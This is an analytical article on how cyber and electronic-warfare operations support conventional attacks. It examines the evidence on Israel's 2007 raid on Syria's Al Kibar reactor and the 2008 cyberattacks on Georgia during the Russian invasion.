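# Cyber operations as enablers of conventional military action

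## What it means for a cyber operation to enable an attack

Armed forces use hacking and jamming to help physical attacks succeed. Before or during a raid, they may blind the opponent's radars, cut its communications, black out a city or locate a particular person. Such an *enabling operation* is meant to make a particular bombing, landing or missile strike easier, safer or more accurate. Discussion of the practice often starts with Israel's air strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007, and by 2026 American generals were describing it in general terms at press conferences. Analysts still disagree about how much these operations contribute.

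To stop an aircraft from crossing its border, a defender must complete several steps in order. A radar must detect the aircraft, and a data link must carry the radar's report to a command post. Someone there must decide that the aircraft is hostile, choose a weapon and give permission to fire. A missile battery must then receive the order, find the aircraft and guide a missile to it. Peter Mattes, a US Air Force intelligence officer writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, divides this work into air surveillance, battle management and weapons control. For surveillance alone, operators or software must turn radar returns into tracks, label each track friend, foe or unknown, and judge whether three tracks close together are three aircraft or one.

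An attacker can interrupt this sequence by bombing. Hacking and jamming offer four other ways to interrupt it, either instead of bombing or in support of it.

- Blind the sensors. An intruder in an early-warning network might shut it down, or leave it running and show its operators an empty sky, or a sky full of aircraft that do not exist. Experts put possibilities like these to the trade news site DefenseScoop for *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025).
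- Cut communications, so that a warning or an order never arrives. One crude method that the political scientists Kostyuk and Gartzke (2022), in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, mention is to flood a mobile phone network with calls and texts until nobody can use it.
- Find targets. According to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, Israel had access to Iranian traffic and security cameras before the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026. The CIA also supplied intelligence from human sources about where he was.
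- Confuse or demoralise people. Just after the first bombs fell in that war, a popular Iranian prayer-time app sent its users the message "help has arrived".

Breaking one link may not be enough. Mattes points out that the air defences of Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011 had few means of communication and gave each unit a fixed role. Newer systems use landlines, fibre, satellites and mobile networks at once, and a battery that loses its command post can contact a higher headquarters directly. He doubts that any single attack could permanently break every critical link, and advises planners to aim to disrupt and delay the defence while applying force. Delay may be enough for the aircraft at the border, since the defence only has to fail while the aircraft is within range.

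The four functions can also conflict, because an attacker who takes down a network can no longer listen to enemy conversations on it. Using data on internet outages in the Russia–Ukraine war, Kostyuk, Dainotti and colleagues (2026) found that disruption was more likely during mobile offensives. When the front was static, both sides had more reason to leave the internet running for coordination, intelligence or deception.

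### Hacking and jamming

A *cyber operation* is an action taken through computer networks or software to spy on, disrupt, alter or destroy a system. Official definitions are broader. The US military's definition, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), covers any use of "cyberspace capabilities" whose main purpose is to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) more usefully limits the term to operations that act on code or data, so bombing a computer centre is not a cyber operation, even if it takes down every network in the region. The effects of a cyber operation can still be physical.

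*Electronic warfare* is the use of radio energy to detect, block or deceive an opponent's radars, radios and navigation. It includes jamming, which drowns out a signal with noise, and spoofing, which sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A *kinetic operation* is military action that uses physical force, for example with bombs, missiles or troops. *Command and control* is the people, networks and procedures that carry orders and reports through an armed force. In the border example, it includes the data link and the command post.

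The distinction between hacking, which uses code, and jamming, which uses energy, is clear when the hacker is on another continent and the jammer flies within sight of the radar. It is less clear when the target network runs over radio. The Congressional Research Service's *Convergence of Cyberspace Operations and Electronic Warfare* (2019) explains that forces can transmit data into a wireless network that has no connection to the internet. The US Air Force's EC-130H Compass Call normally jams enemy radars and communications, but in recent years crews have also used it to send computer code to wireless devices. In those cases, a radio beam delivers the software that produces the effect.

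The US Army has tried to define the line between electromagnetic attack and offensive cyber operations. Earlier attempts relied on tests such as whether code ran on the target, or how many machines lay between attacker and target, but each test produced awkward cases that required more terms. Olson, Catudal and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions*, a study from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, concluded that a clear separation was "infeasible". They proposed describing a transmission in four layers: its power, its waveform (the shape and timing of the wave), its protocol (the rules by which devices exchange information) and its message. A jammer that drowns out a radio signal works through power, while a fake order to an enemy unit works through the message. An attack on the protocol lies somewhere between, and many people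 would call it hacking.

Whether an army labels an operation as cyber or jamming can determine who pays for it, who is responsible for it and who may approve it. These rules reflect a difference in risk. Power and line of sight confine jamming to an area, and an officer can estimate its effect from power, distance and frequency. The effects of a cyber operation are harder to predict because it may pass through other people's computers and spread beyond its target. Distance is a less reliable way to tell the two apart than it used to be, however. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reported that US doctrine now has a term for cyber operations that require sending cyber forces into the field, which helps them get at targets they cannot reach from home.

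American officers use the term "non-kinetic effects" for cyber, electronic and some space operations together. If they say that non-kinetic effects blinded a radar, someone reconstructing the raid can't tell from that statement alone whether hacking was involved.

### With force, instead of it, or apart from it

Kostyuk and Gartzke distinguish three relations between cyber operations and physical force. A cyber operation can be a *complement*, used together with force, as when software disables a radar so that bombers can approach undetected. It can be a *substitute*, used in place of force. Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel allegedly built, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and took the place of Israeli air strikes. A cyber operation can also be *independent*, used without regard to force, as when China stole military and civilian technology from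 the West through computer networks.

An enabling cyber operation complements the forces it supports, but it can also substitute for other forces that could do the same job. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Apache helicopters destroyed Iraqi early-warning radars so that bombers could get through. A cyber operation that disabled such radars today would complement the bombers and substitute for the helicopters.

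Authors also use different terms. Egloff and Shires (2021), in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and State Violence*, use "support" for what Kostyuk and Gartzke call a complement, and keep "complement" for effects that only a cyber operation could produce, such as watching and intimidating large numbers of people across borders. They explain more exactly what support does. It can raise the chance that another action succeeds, reduce the risk of that action, or magnify its effects. An operation can do one of these without the others. For example, blinding a missile battery might save a pilot's life without affecting whether the target is destroyed.

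Kostyuk and Gartzke think that cyber operations rarely complement conventional ones. Their statistics, later published as *Fighting in Cyberspace* (2024), suggest that the two are usually independent. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) likewise found that the timing of cyber actions in Syria was independent of the fighting on the ground. Kostyuk and Gartzke argue that cyber attacks are hard to coordinate with a military campaign because finding a weakness in a particular system takes a long time and is difficult to schedule. Once attackers have exploited that weakness, they must find another, whereas a gun can keep firing as long as it has ammunition. Cyber and conventional operations also serve different purposes. Cyber operations are good for stealing secrets and swaying opinion, but a state that wants its neighbour's land still has to send soldiers.

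How many cyber operations count as enabling an attack depends largely on whether espionage is included. Kostyuk and Gartzke accept that Russia may have benefited from eavesdropping on Ukrainian networks, but they do not regard this as direct support for the fighting, because it did not make artillery shells explode with more force. This test seems too narrow. A shell that lands on the right building does more damage to an army than an identical shell that lands in a field, so if hacking identified the building, it made the attack more accurate. Anyone who counts finding targets as a complement to conventional force will find many more complements than they did.

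### How much did the cyber part add?

The useful measure of how much a cyber operation enabled an attack is its *counterfactual contribution*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. No one can observe what would have happened without it. Attackers also seldom rely on a single method, so a successful attack usually has several possible explanations.

The US strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a cyber operation enabled an attack. Cyber Command, the US military's organisation for cyber operations, took part in some way. But the bombers were stealth aircraft, fighters flew as decoys to draw off the air defences, and DefenseScoop cites a report that Washington had asked Israel to destroy Iranian air defences beforehand. If hackers also switched off a missile battery that night, they might have saved a bomber,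 or the battery might never have detected one anyway.

Planners face the same question in advance, and it can lead them to decide against a cyber operation. Cyber forces generally need access to a system well before they can affect it, a practice known as *pre-positioning*, and they usually lose that access once they use it. If stealth and decoys seem likely to be enough, planners may have reason to save the access for later.

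According to RUSI's commentary, cyber operations are only as good as the capabilities and intelligence they are paired with. This is roughly what people mean when they call cyber a *force multiplier*, something that makes an existing force more effective but achieves little without one.

### Why the public evidence is poor

Governments have good reasons to keep quiet about their cyber operations. An opponent who learns how an intruder got in can fix the weakness, and a state that admits nothing is harder to retaliate against. Even general guidance can be hard to obtain. The US military published its 2018 doctrine for cyber operations, but DefenseScoop described the next edition after seeing a copy.

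Governments also have reasons to disclose cyber operations. Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, sees an emerging American policy of publicising them instead of concealing them. After the raid in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Donald Trump said that Caracas had lost power "due to a certain expertise that we have". In March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that space and cyber operations had left Iran unable "to see, coordinate or respond effectively". Matishak, in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* (2026), called Caine's remarks the most public acknowledgement to date of Cyber Command's part in recent major operations. But Breaking Defense (2026) noted that Caine gave no details. He also credited Space Command, so it is unclear from his remarks how much of the effect came from hacking.

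Vaguer claims of credit are even weaker evidence that a cyber operation enabled an attack. One of DefenseScoop's sources said that many parts of the Pentagon want to be involved in a high-profile operation to prove their value. Gary Brown, Cyber Command's first senior legal counsel, told the site that every US military operation now has a cyber component, if only on the intelligence side. "Supported by Cyber Command" could therefore mean that hackers disabled the enemy's air defences, or that technicians kept the bombers' own communications running.

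Independent observers can see some effects, but not always their cause. Iran's government often shuts down the country's internet in a crisis, and Williams notes that this can make it unclear whether the state or an attacker caused an outage. RUSI also cautions that many of the disruptions hacker groups reported during the 2026 war were unconfirmed.

The largest gap in the published data on cyber operations is failures and cancelled plans. Most of the data come from defenders, as Egloff and Shires point out, and defenders cannot report an operation that the other side considered and dropped. Egloff and Shires describe two cancelled plans that became public. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States considered a cyberattack to disable the country's financial system but decided against it because the consequences were too uncertain. In 2011, American officials debated whether to hack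 Libya's air defences to protect NATO aircraft. They doubted that the tools would be ready in time, worried about setting a precedent for Russia and China, and were unsure whether the president could order the attack without informing Congress.

The intervention in Libya went ahead without the cyber operation that planners had wanted, so it offers a rare comparison with air campaigns that had one. It is a weak guide to later wars because Libya's air defences belonged to the older, less connected generation that Mattes describes.

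## 2007: the Israeli strike on Syria's reactor

On the night of 5 September 2007, eight Israeli fighter jets took off for the Syrian desert, where they destroyed a nuclear reactor that was nearly ready to run. None of the jets was a stealth aircraft, and Syria had been building up its air defences for forty years. Yet Israeli officials say Syria fired no missiles at them. Writers on cyber warfare often say this was because Israel hacked the Syrian air defence network, and the raid has become their standard example of a cyber operation that let bombers through. Israel has never confirmed this. Other explanations are ordinary jamming, the bombing of a radar station, or a secret switch built into Syria's radar.

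### How Israel found the reactor

The hacking with the strongest evidence targeted one man's computer. Salon's *How Israel destroyed Syria's Al Kibar nuclear reactor* (2009), a reprint of a Der Spiegel investigation, reports that in 2004 the US National Security Agency noticed many telephone calls between North Korea and a place in the Syrian desert called Al Kibar. By April 2006 Israel had spotted a suspicious building in the area, but overhead images could not show what was inside.

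Israel obtained evidence of the reactor from a Syrian official's computer. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, a New Yorker article based on talks with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, writes that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was out in March 2007. They copied about three dozen photographs from his computer, which showed North Korean workers and a plutonium reactor much like North Korea's own at Yongbyon. Der Spiegel's reporters had placed the theft in a London hotel in late 2006, where agents installed a program on a Syrian official's laptop that secretly copied its data. Oleson (2019), in *The Destruction of Al-Kibar*, writes that the agents copied the drive in Vienna and also left a program behind to monitor what Othman did next.

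Former officials have confirmed the outline. Amos Yadlin, who ran Israeli military intelligence in 2007, and David Siman-Tov wrote in INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* that the Mossad's work in Europe was the most significant step in confirming the suspicion that Syria was building a reactor. Kostyuk and Gartzke would probably not count this as support for the strike, since it was espionage. But the photographs made an unexplained building in the desert a target, and Makovsky reports that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert pledged to destroy it as soon as possible after seeing the findings.

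### The raid

Olmert first asked the United States to bomb the reactor, and President George W. Bush declined. Israel then chose a small strike that it would not acknowledge, reasoning that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would rather deny having a reactor than start a war over it. In a letter to the crews, the air force commander told them to destroy the target, lose no aircraft and keep as "low signature" as possible (Defense News, *Just declassified how an Israeli operation derailed Syria's nuclear weapons drive*, 2018).

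In Makovsky's account, four F-15s and four F-16s flew north along the Mediterranean coast, then turned east and followed the Syrian-Turkish border to avoid radar. Between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m. the pilots radioed the code word "Arizona", meaning they had dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building. The bombs killed at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen. That afternoon the Syrian state news agency said that air defence units had confronted Israeli aircraft and driven them off after they dropped munitions in an empty area. Syria did not retaliate.

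Until 21 March 2018, Israel's military censor let the Israeli press report the strike only by citing foreign sources. The military then released video, documents and an eight-page summary. Defense News's long report on the release covers the intelligence work, squadrons, bases and timing, but mentions neither hacking nor jamming.

Accounts still differ on even the simple facts. Heller (2018), in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, an Associated Press report on the same release, lists eight F-15s and no F-16s. Der Spiegel reported that ten F-15s took off and seven went on to Syria. The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2018) reports that the jets flew in over Lebanon and out over Turkey. Since journalists disagree about the type of aircraft, which the military announced, their accounts of the electronic methods it kept secret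 are unlikely to be more reliable.

### Ordinary jamming

In one of the earliest detailed reports, published in the Sunday Times at the start of October 2007, Mahnaimi (2007) wrote that F-15s and specialist aircraft over the Mediterranean had jammed Syria's Russian-made radar and the Syrian army's communications. Five years later, Makovsky wrote that the Israelis had blinded the air defences with "standard electronic scrambling tools". He does not say which of his official sources told him this, but he spoke to more insiders than the other reporters are known to have. In 2018, Melman and Raviv also credited jamming in *Three Minutes over Syria*, in a passage that the blog The Patriot Factor (2018) reposted.

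A radar sends out a pulse of radio energy and listens for the echo. The energy spreads out on the way to the aircraft and spreads out again on the way back, so doubling the distance makes the echo sixteen times weaker. A jammer on the aircraft has an easier job because its noise only has to travel one way. Doubling the distance makes the noise just four times weaker. Far from the radar, therefore, even a small jammer can drown out the echo. The ratio of jamming to echo at the radar's receiver is

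J/S = 4πR² × Pⱼ / (Pᵣ × G × σ)

Here R is the distance in metres and Pⱼ is the jammer's effective power, which includes any focusing by its antenna. Pᵣ is the radar's power, and G is its antenna gain, or how strongly the antenna concentrates that power in one direction. The last term, σ, is the target aircraft's radar cross-section, the area in square metres it appears to have on radar.

If a radar has a power of 100 kilowatts and a gain of 1,000, and an aircraft has a cross-section of 10 square metres, the bottom of the fraction is one billion. With a 1-kilowatt jammer on the aircraft, the ratio is 4πR² divided by one million, so at 50 kilometres the noise is about 31,000 times stronger than the echo. If the noise has to be at least 10 times stronger to hide the aircraft, setting the ratio to 10 gives R² = 10,000,000 / 4π, or about 796,000, so R is about 890 metres. The radar can detect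 the aircraft through the jamming only inside that distance, which engineers call the burn-through range. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers it in less than four seconds.

Real radars do better than this one. They can change frequency, which forces the jammer to spread its noise over a wide band. If only a hundredth of the noise falls on the frequencies the radar is using, the burn-through range grows tenfold, to 8.9 kilometres. They can also add up many echoes from the same aircraft, which build up faster than random noise.

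The specialist aircraft in Mahnaimi's report would have faced a harder problem, since they stayed over the sea while the bombers flew on. A jammer in that position usually has to get its noise in through the sides of the radar's antenna, where reception is poor. Put the same 1-kilowatt jammer 100 kilometres from the radar, and assume that the antenna is a thousand times less sensitive in its direction. The radar would then pick up the bombers about 53 kilometres away. Air forces therefore give this job to aircraft with much stronger transmitters. (Satellite navigation is far easier to jam, since its signals are already very faint when they reach the ground.)

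Noise jamming also alerts the defender, because operators whose screens fill with interference know that someone is jamming them and roughly from which direction, even if they can't tell how far away the aircraft are. Jamming could therefore explain why Syria did not shoot, but it would not explain a failure to notice the raid, and it is unclear whether there was one. The Syrian announcement gave the direction the jets had come from and a time close to the real one, which suggests that someone had tracked them. But it came about 14 hours after the bombing, and by then the government could have worked out both details from witnesses.

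Some jammers deceive a radar instead of drowning out the echo, by recording its pulse and sending it back slightly late. Each microsecond of delay makes the aircraft seem 150 metres farther away than it is. Israel had long experience of deceiving Syrian crews. In Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982, it used unmanned aircraft to provoke and deceive Syria's missile batteries, according to ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007). Crews that switched on their radars to track the drones revealed their positions, and Israeli forces destroyed most of the batteries. Air forces use the term *suppression of air defences* for stopping radars and missile batteries from working, by any means, while aircraft pass. Israel did this in 1982 without having to enter a computer network.

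### A bombed radar station

The claim that Israel also bombed a radar comes from Aviation Week, an American aerospace magazine. In late November, *Israel Shows Electronic Prowess* (Fulghum, Wall and Butler, 2007) reported that the United States monitored Syria's electronic emissions during the attack. According to unnamed American sources, the Israelis first struck a single radar site at Tall al-Abyad, near the Turkish border, with electronic attack and precision bombs. The sources said Syria's entire radar system went off the air almost immediately and stayed off during the raid.

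Der Spiegel's reporters, who spoke to participants on condition of anonymity, later partly supported this account. In the version that Salon reprinted, the F-15s destroyed a radar station near the border with precision-guided weapons and reached the reactor area 18 minutes later. But Makovsky does not mention a bombed radar, and bombing one fits poorly with an order to keep a low signature. The place name is also a little suspicious. In early October, Aviation Week cited Assad as saying that the Israelis had hit a construction site at Tall al-Abyad. By November, reports placed the construction site on the Euphrates and the radar station at Tall al-Abyad.

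If the American analysts were right that the radars went silent together, this would be the most important observation in the case, because destroying one station would not normally switch off the others. The cause would still be unclear, since an intruder in the network could have shut the radars down, or a commander could have ordered them off for fear of missiles that home in on radar signals. Fulghum and his colleagues also noted that Syria's air defences were centralised and relied on dedicated radio links, so a disruption at the centre could have spread widely.

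### Entry into the network

The hacking explanation first appeared in a blog post of 3 October 2007, *Why Syria's Air Defenses Failed to Detect Israelis* (Fulghum, 2007). Fulghum cited unnamed people from the US aerospace industry and retired military officials, who indicated that Israel had used "a technology like" Suter, an American system for attacking networks from the air. He did not report that Israel had Suter itself.

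BAE Systems developed Suter for the US Air Force. It is named after Colonel Richard "Moody" Suter, who founded the Red Flag exercises. Airforce Technology, a trade site, explained in March 2008 how Suter works with a companion system that finds the target. When a radar or radio transmits, one aircraft measures the direction of the signal and alerts others to do the same. Three bearings are enough to place the transmitter within a few hundred feet. A Compass Call jamming aircraft then beams data into the enemy's antennas, while an RC-135 Rivet Joint listens to the enemy's signals to check whether the data are having the intended effect. Fulghum and his colleagues reported that Israel had built a similar capability into two modified Gulfstream business jets in time for its 2006 war in Lebanon.

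Fulghum's sources said that such a system, once inside, could show the attackers what the enemy's sensors detected and feed in false targets and misleading messages. It could also give the attackers a system administrator's powers, so that they could turn the sensors away from approaching aircraft.

Each of these would be an improvement on jamming. Attackers who can see the defender's radar picture know whether they have been detected, while a pilot using a jammer has to guess. A false track inserted into the network reaches the command post as ordinary data, so its effect doesn't depend on transmitter power or distance. A radar pointed the wrong way shows an empty screen with no sign of interference. Intrusion would therefore explain an undetected raid better than noise jamming does. But a missile battery with its own radar might still detect the aircraft unless the attackers had reached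 that radar too.

The November report went further than the blog post. It cited American analysts who believed that Israel had entered Syrian networks both by radio from the air and through links between computers, and an intelligence specialist who described separate intrusions into Syria's command and control. The analysts also reported "some brute-force jamming". It is not clear from their account how much the hacking, jamming and bombing each contributed.

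These sources may have had better information than most, if American sensors really were recording Syria's emissions that night. But Fulghum and Barrie (2007), in *A Closer Look at Israel's Syria Raid*, the magazine's longer October report, noted that the US officials faulted the Pentagon for being too slow to make cyber warfare operational, and an Israeli hacking success suited that argument. The only senior Israeli whom the November report quoted by name was Pinchas Buchris, director general of the defence ministry. Speaking of network attack in general, without mentioning Syria, he said that he had doubted it five years earlier, "But we did it."

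The doubts disappeared as others repeated the story. The version of the October report that ABC News carried cautioned that it was "not known" which electronic methods Israel had combined. Two days later, OODA Loop's *CNA and Operation Orchard* (2007) summarised media reports as indicating that Israel had used a computer network attack to shut down Syria's air defence network. By the following March, Airforce Technology was writing that the entire network had "crashed", although the American analysts had described only radars going off the air. In 2018, The War Zone called the use of Suter "widely believed" and gave no source.

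The Israeli press did not provide an independent check either. In *What did Israel bomb in Syria*, Hersh found that Israeli newspapers under censorship had resorted to repeating what foreign papers printed. If the claim appeared in both an American magazine and an Israeli newspaper, both reports may well have relied on the same anonymous officials.

### A switch in the hardware

The hidden-switch theory has the weakest origin of all. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, traced it to bloggers who speculated that someone had built a "backdoor" into the commercial chips in a Syrian radar, so that a coded signal could shut it down. The article also quoted an anonymous American defence contractor, who claimed that a European chip maker had built such switches into its processors. But he was talking about French military equipment, not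 Syria's radar, and the magazine could not confirm his claim.

The two stories later merged. In a New York Times article, *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons*, Markoff (2009) wrote that IEEE Spectrum had cited a European industry source when it raised the possibility that Israel used a kill switch in Syria. His description does not match what Adee published in May, though he dated the report to December 2008 and may have meant another article. He added one new source, an American semiconductor executive who claimed direct knowledge of the operation and said that Americans had given the technology for disabling the radars to Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency. The executive was anonymous, and Markoff could not verify the claim. A hidden switch is technically possible, but the only evidence that Israel used one in Syria is speculation and this executive's claim.

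### What the raid can prove

Lawyers and strategists now treat the raid as an established cyber case. *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in a legal toolkit from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, uses the raid to illustrate deception through computer networks in wartime. The entry acknowledges that accounts differ, but it lists the crash of Syria's whole radar network as a result of the operation, citing Airforce Technology's retelling of Aviation Week's account.

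Even if Israel did hack the network, the jets might have got through without it, because Syria had left the reactor almost undefended to avoid drawing attention to it. According to Oleson, there were no surface-to-air missiles nearby. Israel Matzav's *High tech and low tech in Syria* (2007) quotes an Israeli official who told Aviation Week that the site was so secret that the Syrian government had not told its own military about it, which left the air defences unprepared.

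The Israeli military confirmed that its aircraft also flew low, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018). Flying low delays detection because radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon. Over flat ground, an antenna 10 metres high cannot detect an aircraft flying at 100 metres until it is about 54 kilometres away, and a fast jet covers that distance in under four minutes. In that time the defenders would have had to complete every step from detection to firing.

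The War Zone still thinks it unlikely that eight ordinary jets could have crossed Syria unnoticed, even at low altitude, without some kind of electronic warfare. That seems right, and most of the detailed accounts include some form of electronic attack, but jamming would have been enough. Yadlin told Defense News that he had worried only about whether the attack would start a war, not about whether it would succeed. He may have been confident because he was counting on electronic help, but he did not say what kind.

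The raid is therefore fairly good evidence that electronic attack can help ordinary aircraft cross a defended border, but poor evidence that hacking can. It does not show how much hacking adds to jamming, low flying and surprise, and the same problem applies to the disruption of Iran's air defences in 2025. The theft of Othman's photographs is stronger evidence of a cyber contribution in 2007, because without them Israel would have had much less reason to send the aircraft.

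## 2008: cyberattacks during the Russia–Georgia war

In August 2008 hackers attacked dozens of Georgian websites while Russian troops were invading the country. Unlike the supposed intrusion into Syria's air defences a year earlier, these attacks were public, and security companies measured them as they happened. Analysts still disagree about whether the Russian military directed the hackers and whether the attacks helped it.

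The war was over South Ossetia, a region on the Russian border that had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s. The fighting lasted five days, but the cyberattacks began weeks earlier and continued until the end of August. Most of the dates below come from *International Cyber Incidents* (Tikk, Kaska and Vihul, 2010), a CCDCOE legal study. Details of the Russian exercise come from *The Russo-Georgian War 2008* (2012).

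| Date | The war | The cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Russia has about 8,000 soldiers near the border for an exercise | A flood of traffic takes the Georgian president's website offline for more than 24 hours |
| 7 August | In the evening, Georgian forces attack the separatists in South Ossetia | Some investigators date the first wave to this day |
| 8 August | Russian forces invade | Floods hit government and news sites |
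| 9 August | Georgia imposes a state of war | Attackers flood the largest commercial bank; the National Bank orders all banks to stop electronic services; Georgia starts moving sites abroad |
| 11 August | Fighting continues | The foreign ministry issues a statement from a Google blog |
| 12 August | Ceasefire | Most botnet floods begin to subside; an attack script spreads on Russian forums |
| 13 August | | Many home computers in Russia send floods to government sites |
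| 18 August | | The National Bank reports that banks are operating normally |
| 27 August | The day before, Russia recognised South Ossetia's independence | The last large attack hits the foreign ministry |

The most detailed investigation came from the US Cyber Consequences Unit, an independent research institute that monitored the attacks until 16 August. It gave its full report only to American officials and selected security professionals, but published a summary. According to Route Fifty's *Russian military, organized crime in on cyberattacks against Georgia* (2009), the institute counted 11 government and news sites attacked in the first wave and 43 more in the second, including those of banks, businesses and other government bodies.

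### Floods, defacements and volunteers

Most of the attacks were *denial-of-service attacks*, which flood a website or server with traffic until it stops responding. The traffic usually comes from a *botnet*, a network of computers that someone controls without their owners' knowledge. A command server sends each computer instructions on what to send and where. The traffic can fill a website's network connection, so that ordinary visitors cannot get through, or overload its server. The most effective tool used against Georgian sites overloaded servers by requesting pages that did not exist, which used up their computing capacity on searches for those pages. It could attack 17 Georgian sites at once.

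The average flood lasted two hours and 15 minutes, and the longest lasted six hours. Arbor Networks, a security company, measured one at 814 megabits a second. Caucasus Network, part of the company that sold about 90 per cent of Georgia's internet access, probably had three international lines that could each carry 155 megabits a second. A flood of that size would have been about 1.75 times their combined capacity.

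Intruders also defaced websites by replacing their contents. President Mikheil Saakashvili's site displayed a slideshow that paired photographs of him with photographs of Adolf Hitler in similar poses.

After the first botnet attacks, volunteers joined in. Forums such as StopGeorgia.ru offered attack software and a list of 36 main targets, including the Georgian parliament and the American and British embassies. *Understanding Cyberwarfare* (White 2018), a US Army cyber officer's study of the war, describes a hierarchy in which skilled forum leaders supplied tools and targets to less skilled followers, who needed almost no training. *Georgia's Cyber Left Hook* (Korns and Kastenberg 2009) quotes a journalist who found and downloaded the software to see how hard it was to join. He was ready to attack in less than an hour, without any contact from the Kremlin.

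Such auxiliaries are useful to a government because they mobilise quickly, need no state training and are hard to trace back to it. But they are hard to control. White notes that the attacks used infrastructure in more than sixty countries. Some of the hijacked computers continued to attack unrelated shopping sites during the campaign, and some of the groups that attacked Georgia also attacked Russian news sites.

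### A country with few ways out

Georgia had only a few international internet connections, and they ran through its neighbours. Tikk and her colleagues found conflicting accounts of how much these connections depended on Russia. One analysis counted thirteen links, nearly half of them through Russia. Another found that most Georgian networks connected through Turkey or Azerbaijan, but that the traffic through Azerbaijan then passed through Russia. A Black Sea cable to Bulgaria would have provided another route, but construction did not finish until November.

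Georgia also lacked an internet exchange point, a place where a country's internet providers pass traffic directly to one another. Without one, traffic between two Georgian providers might travel abroad and back. Estonia had an exchange point when it suffered similar attacks in 2007, so it could block most of the hostile foreign traffic and keep its domestic internet running. If Georgia had blocked foreign traffic, it would have cut off its own users as well.

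Georgia first tried blocking traffic from Russian IP addresses, but the attackers disguised theirs or used servers in other countries. The Georgian-born head of Tulip Systems, a web-hosting company in Atlanta, then offered her servers, and on 9 August the government began moving important sites there, including the president's. Estonia hosted the foreign ministry's site, and Poland's president published Georgian press releases on his website. Google, whose connections were much harder to overwhelm than Tbilisi's, let the ministry use its blogging service.

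After the sites moved to Atlanta, the attackers flooded Tulip's servers there too. Korns and Kastenberg, both US Air Force officers, worried that a private company had endangered American neutrality without asking the US government. Tikk and her colleagues were less concerned, because the 1907 Hague rules do not require a neutral state to stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone lines.

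### Did the hackers know the military plans?

The Cyber Consequences Unit concluded that civilians carried out the attacks, with help from Russian organised crime, and that the organisers had advance notice of Russia's military plans. *New Study Provides Evidence of Russian Planning of Wartime Cyber-Attack on Georgia* (Nilsson, 2009) summarises its reasoning. The attackers had software and target lists ready within hours, and had made some of the material for use against Georgia up to two years earlier. The attacks also started and stopped at about the same time as the military campaign. The unit inferred that someone had told the organisers to begin before the public knew about the invasion.

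That inference depends heavily on when the attacks began. The institute put the start on 7 August. But Shadowserver, a volunteer group that tracks botnets, first recorded an attack at 2:40 p.m. on 8 August, more than half a day after the Georgian offensive began. If Shadowserver's time is right, the organisers could have learned of the fighting from the news and then quickly directed an existing botnet at a new target.

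The preparations are also limited evidence that the hackers knew the plans for August 2008. A tool made two years earlier shows only that someone expected to attack Georgia. By late July, Russian troops were exercising on the border, which gave hackers good reason to expect a war.

The end of the campaign only partly fits the institute's account. The botnet floods began to subside around the ceasefire, as they might have if their operators were working with the army. But volunteers were still attacking the next day, and the large attack on the foreign ministry came two weeks later.

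The most suggestive evidence that the hackers coordinated with the Russian military concerns Gori, a Georgian city near South Ossetia. *Cyberwar Case Study* (Hollis, 2011) quotes Don Jackson of the security company SecureWorks, who said that floods of traffic shut down official and local news sites in Gori before Russian aircraft arrived. Jackson asked how the hackers knew that Russia would bomb Gori rather than the capital. They may have had inside information, or they may have guessed from the city's location, since Gori was an obvious target for an army coming from South Ossetia. To judge which is more likely, one would need to know how many other towns lost their websites but were never bombed.

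The institute also pointed out that Russia had not bombed news media and communications facilities, which are usual targets in an invasion. It reasoned that the cyberattacks had already put them out of action, so bombing was unnecessary. If so, the hacking replaced some of the bombing. But flooding a television station's website doesn't stop its transmitter, and a commander who wanted a station silenced for the whole war could hardly rely on attacks that lasted about two hours on average. Russia also spared other valuable targets. Hollis notes that it bombed all around the Baku–Ceyhan oil pipeline without hitting it, although hackers had not disabled it. Russia may have spared the media facilities for political reasons too.

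The timing makes it plausible that the first attackers had some contact with people in the Russian state. It is much weaker evidence of such contact for the later volunteers, who could get everything they needed from a public forum.

### Evidence of state command

No one has published direct evidence that the Russian state ordered the attacks, and Russia denied involvement. Project Grey Goose, a volunteer investigation by more than 100 security experts, searched Russian hacker forums and found no mention of state organisations directing the campaign. Its first report concluded that officials had done little to discourage the attacks but seemed not to have ordered them, according to iTnews' *Hackers rather than government blamed for cyber attacks on Georgia*. Its second report, however, found a "strong likelihood" that Russia's military intelligence and security services had planned the campaign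 and used a youth group, Nashi, as an intermediary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grey Goose 2 ties Kremlin more closely to Georgia cyber-attacks*.

Jackson found that some of the command servers had addresses belonging to Russian state-operated companies, but he cautioned that hackers might have taken over those machines.

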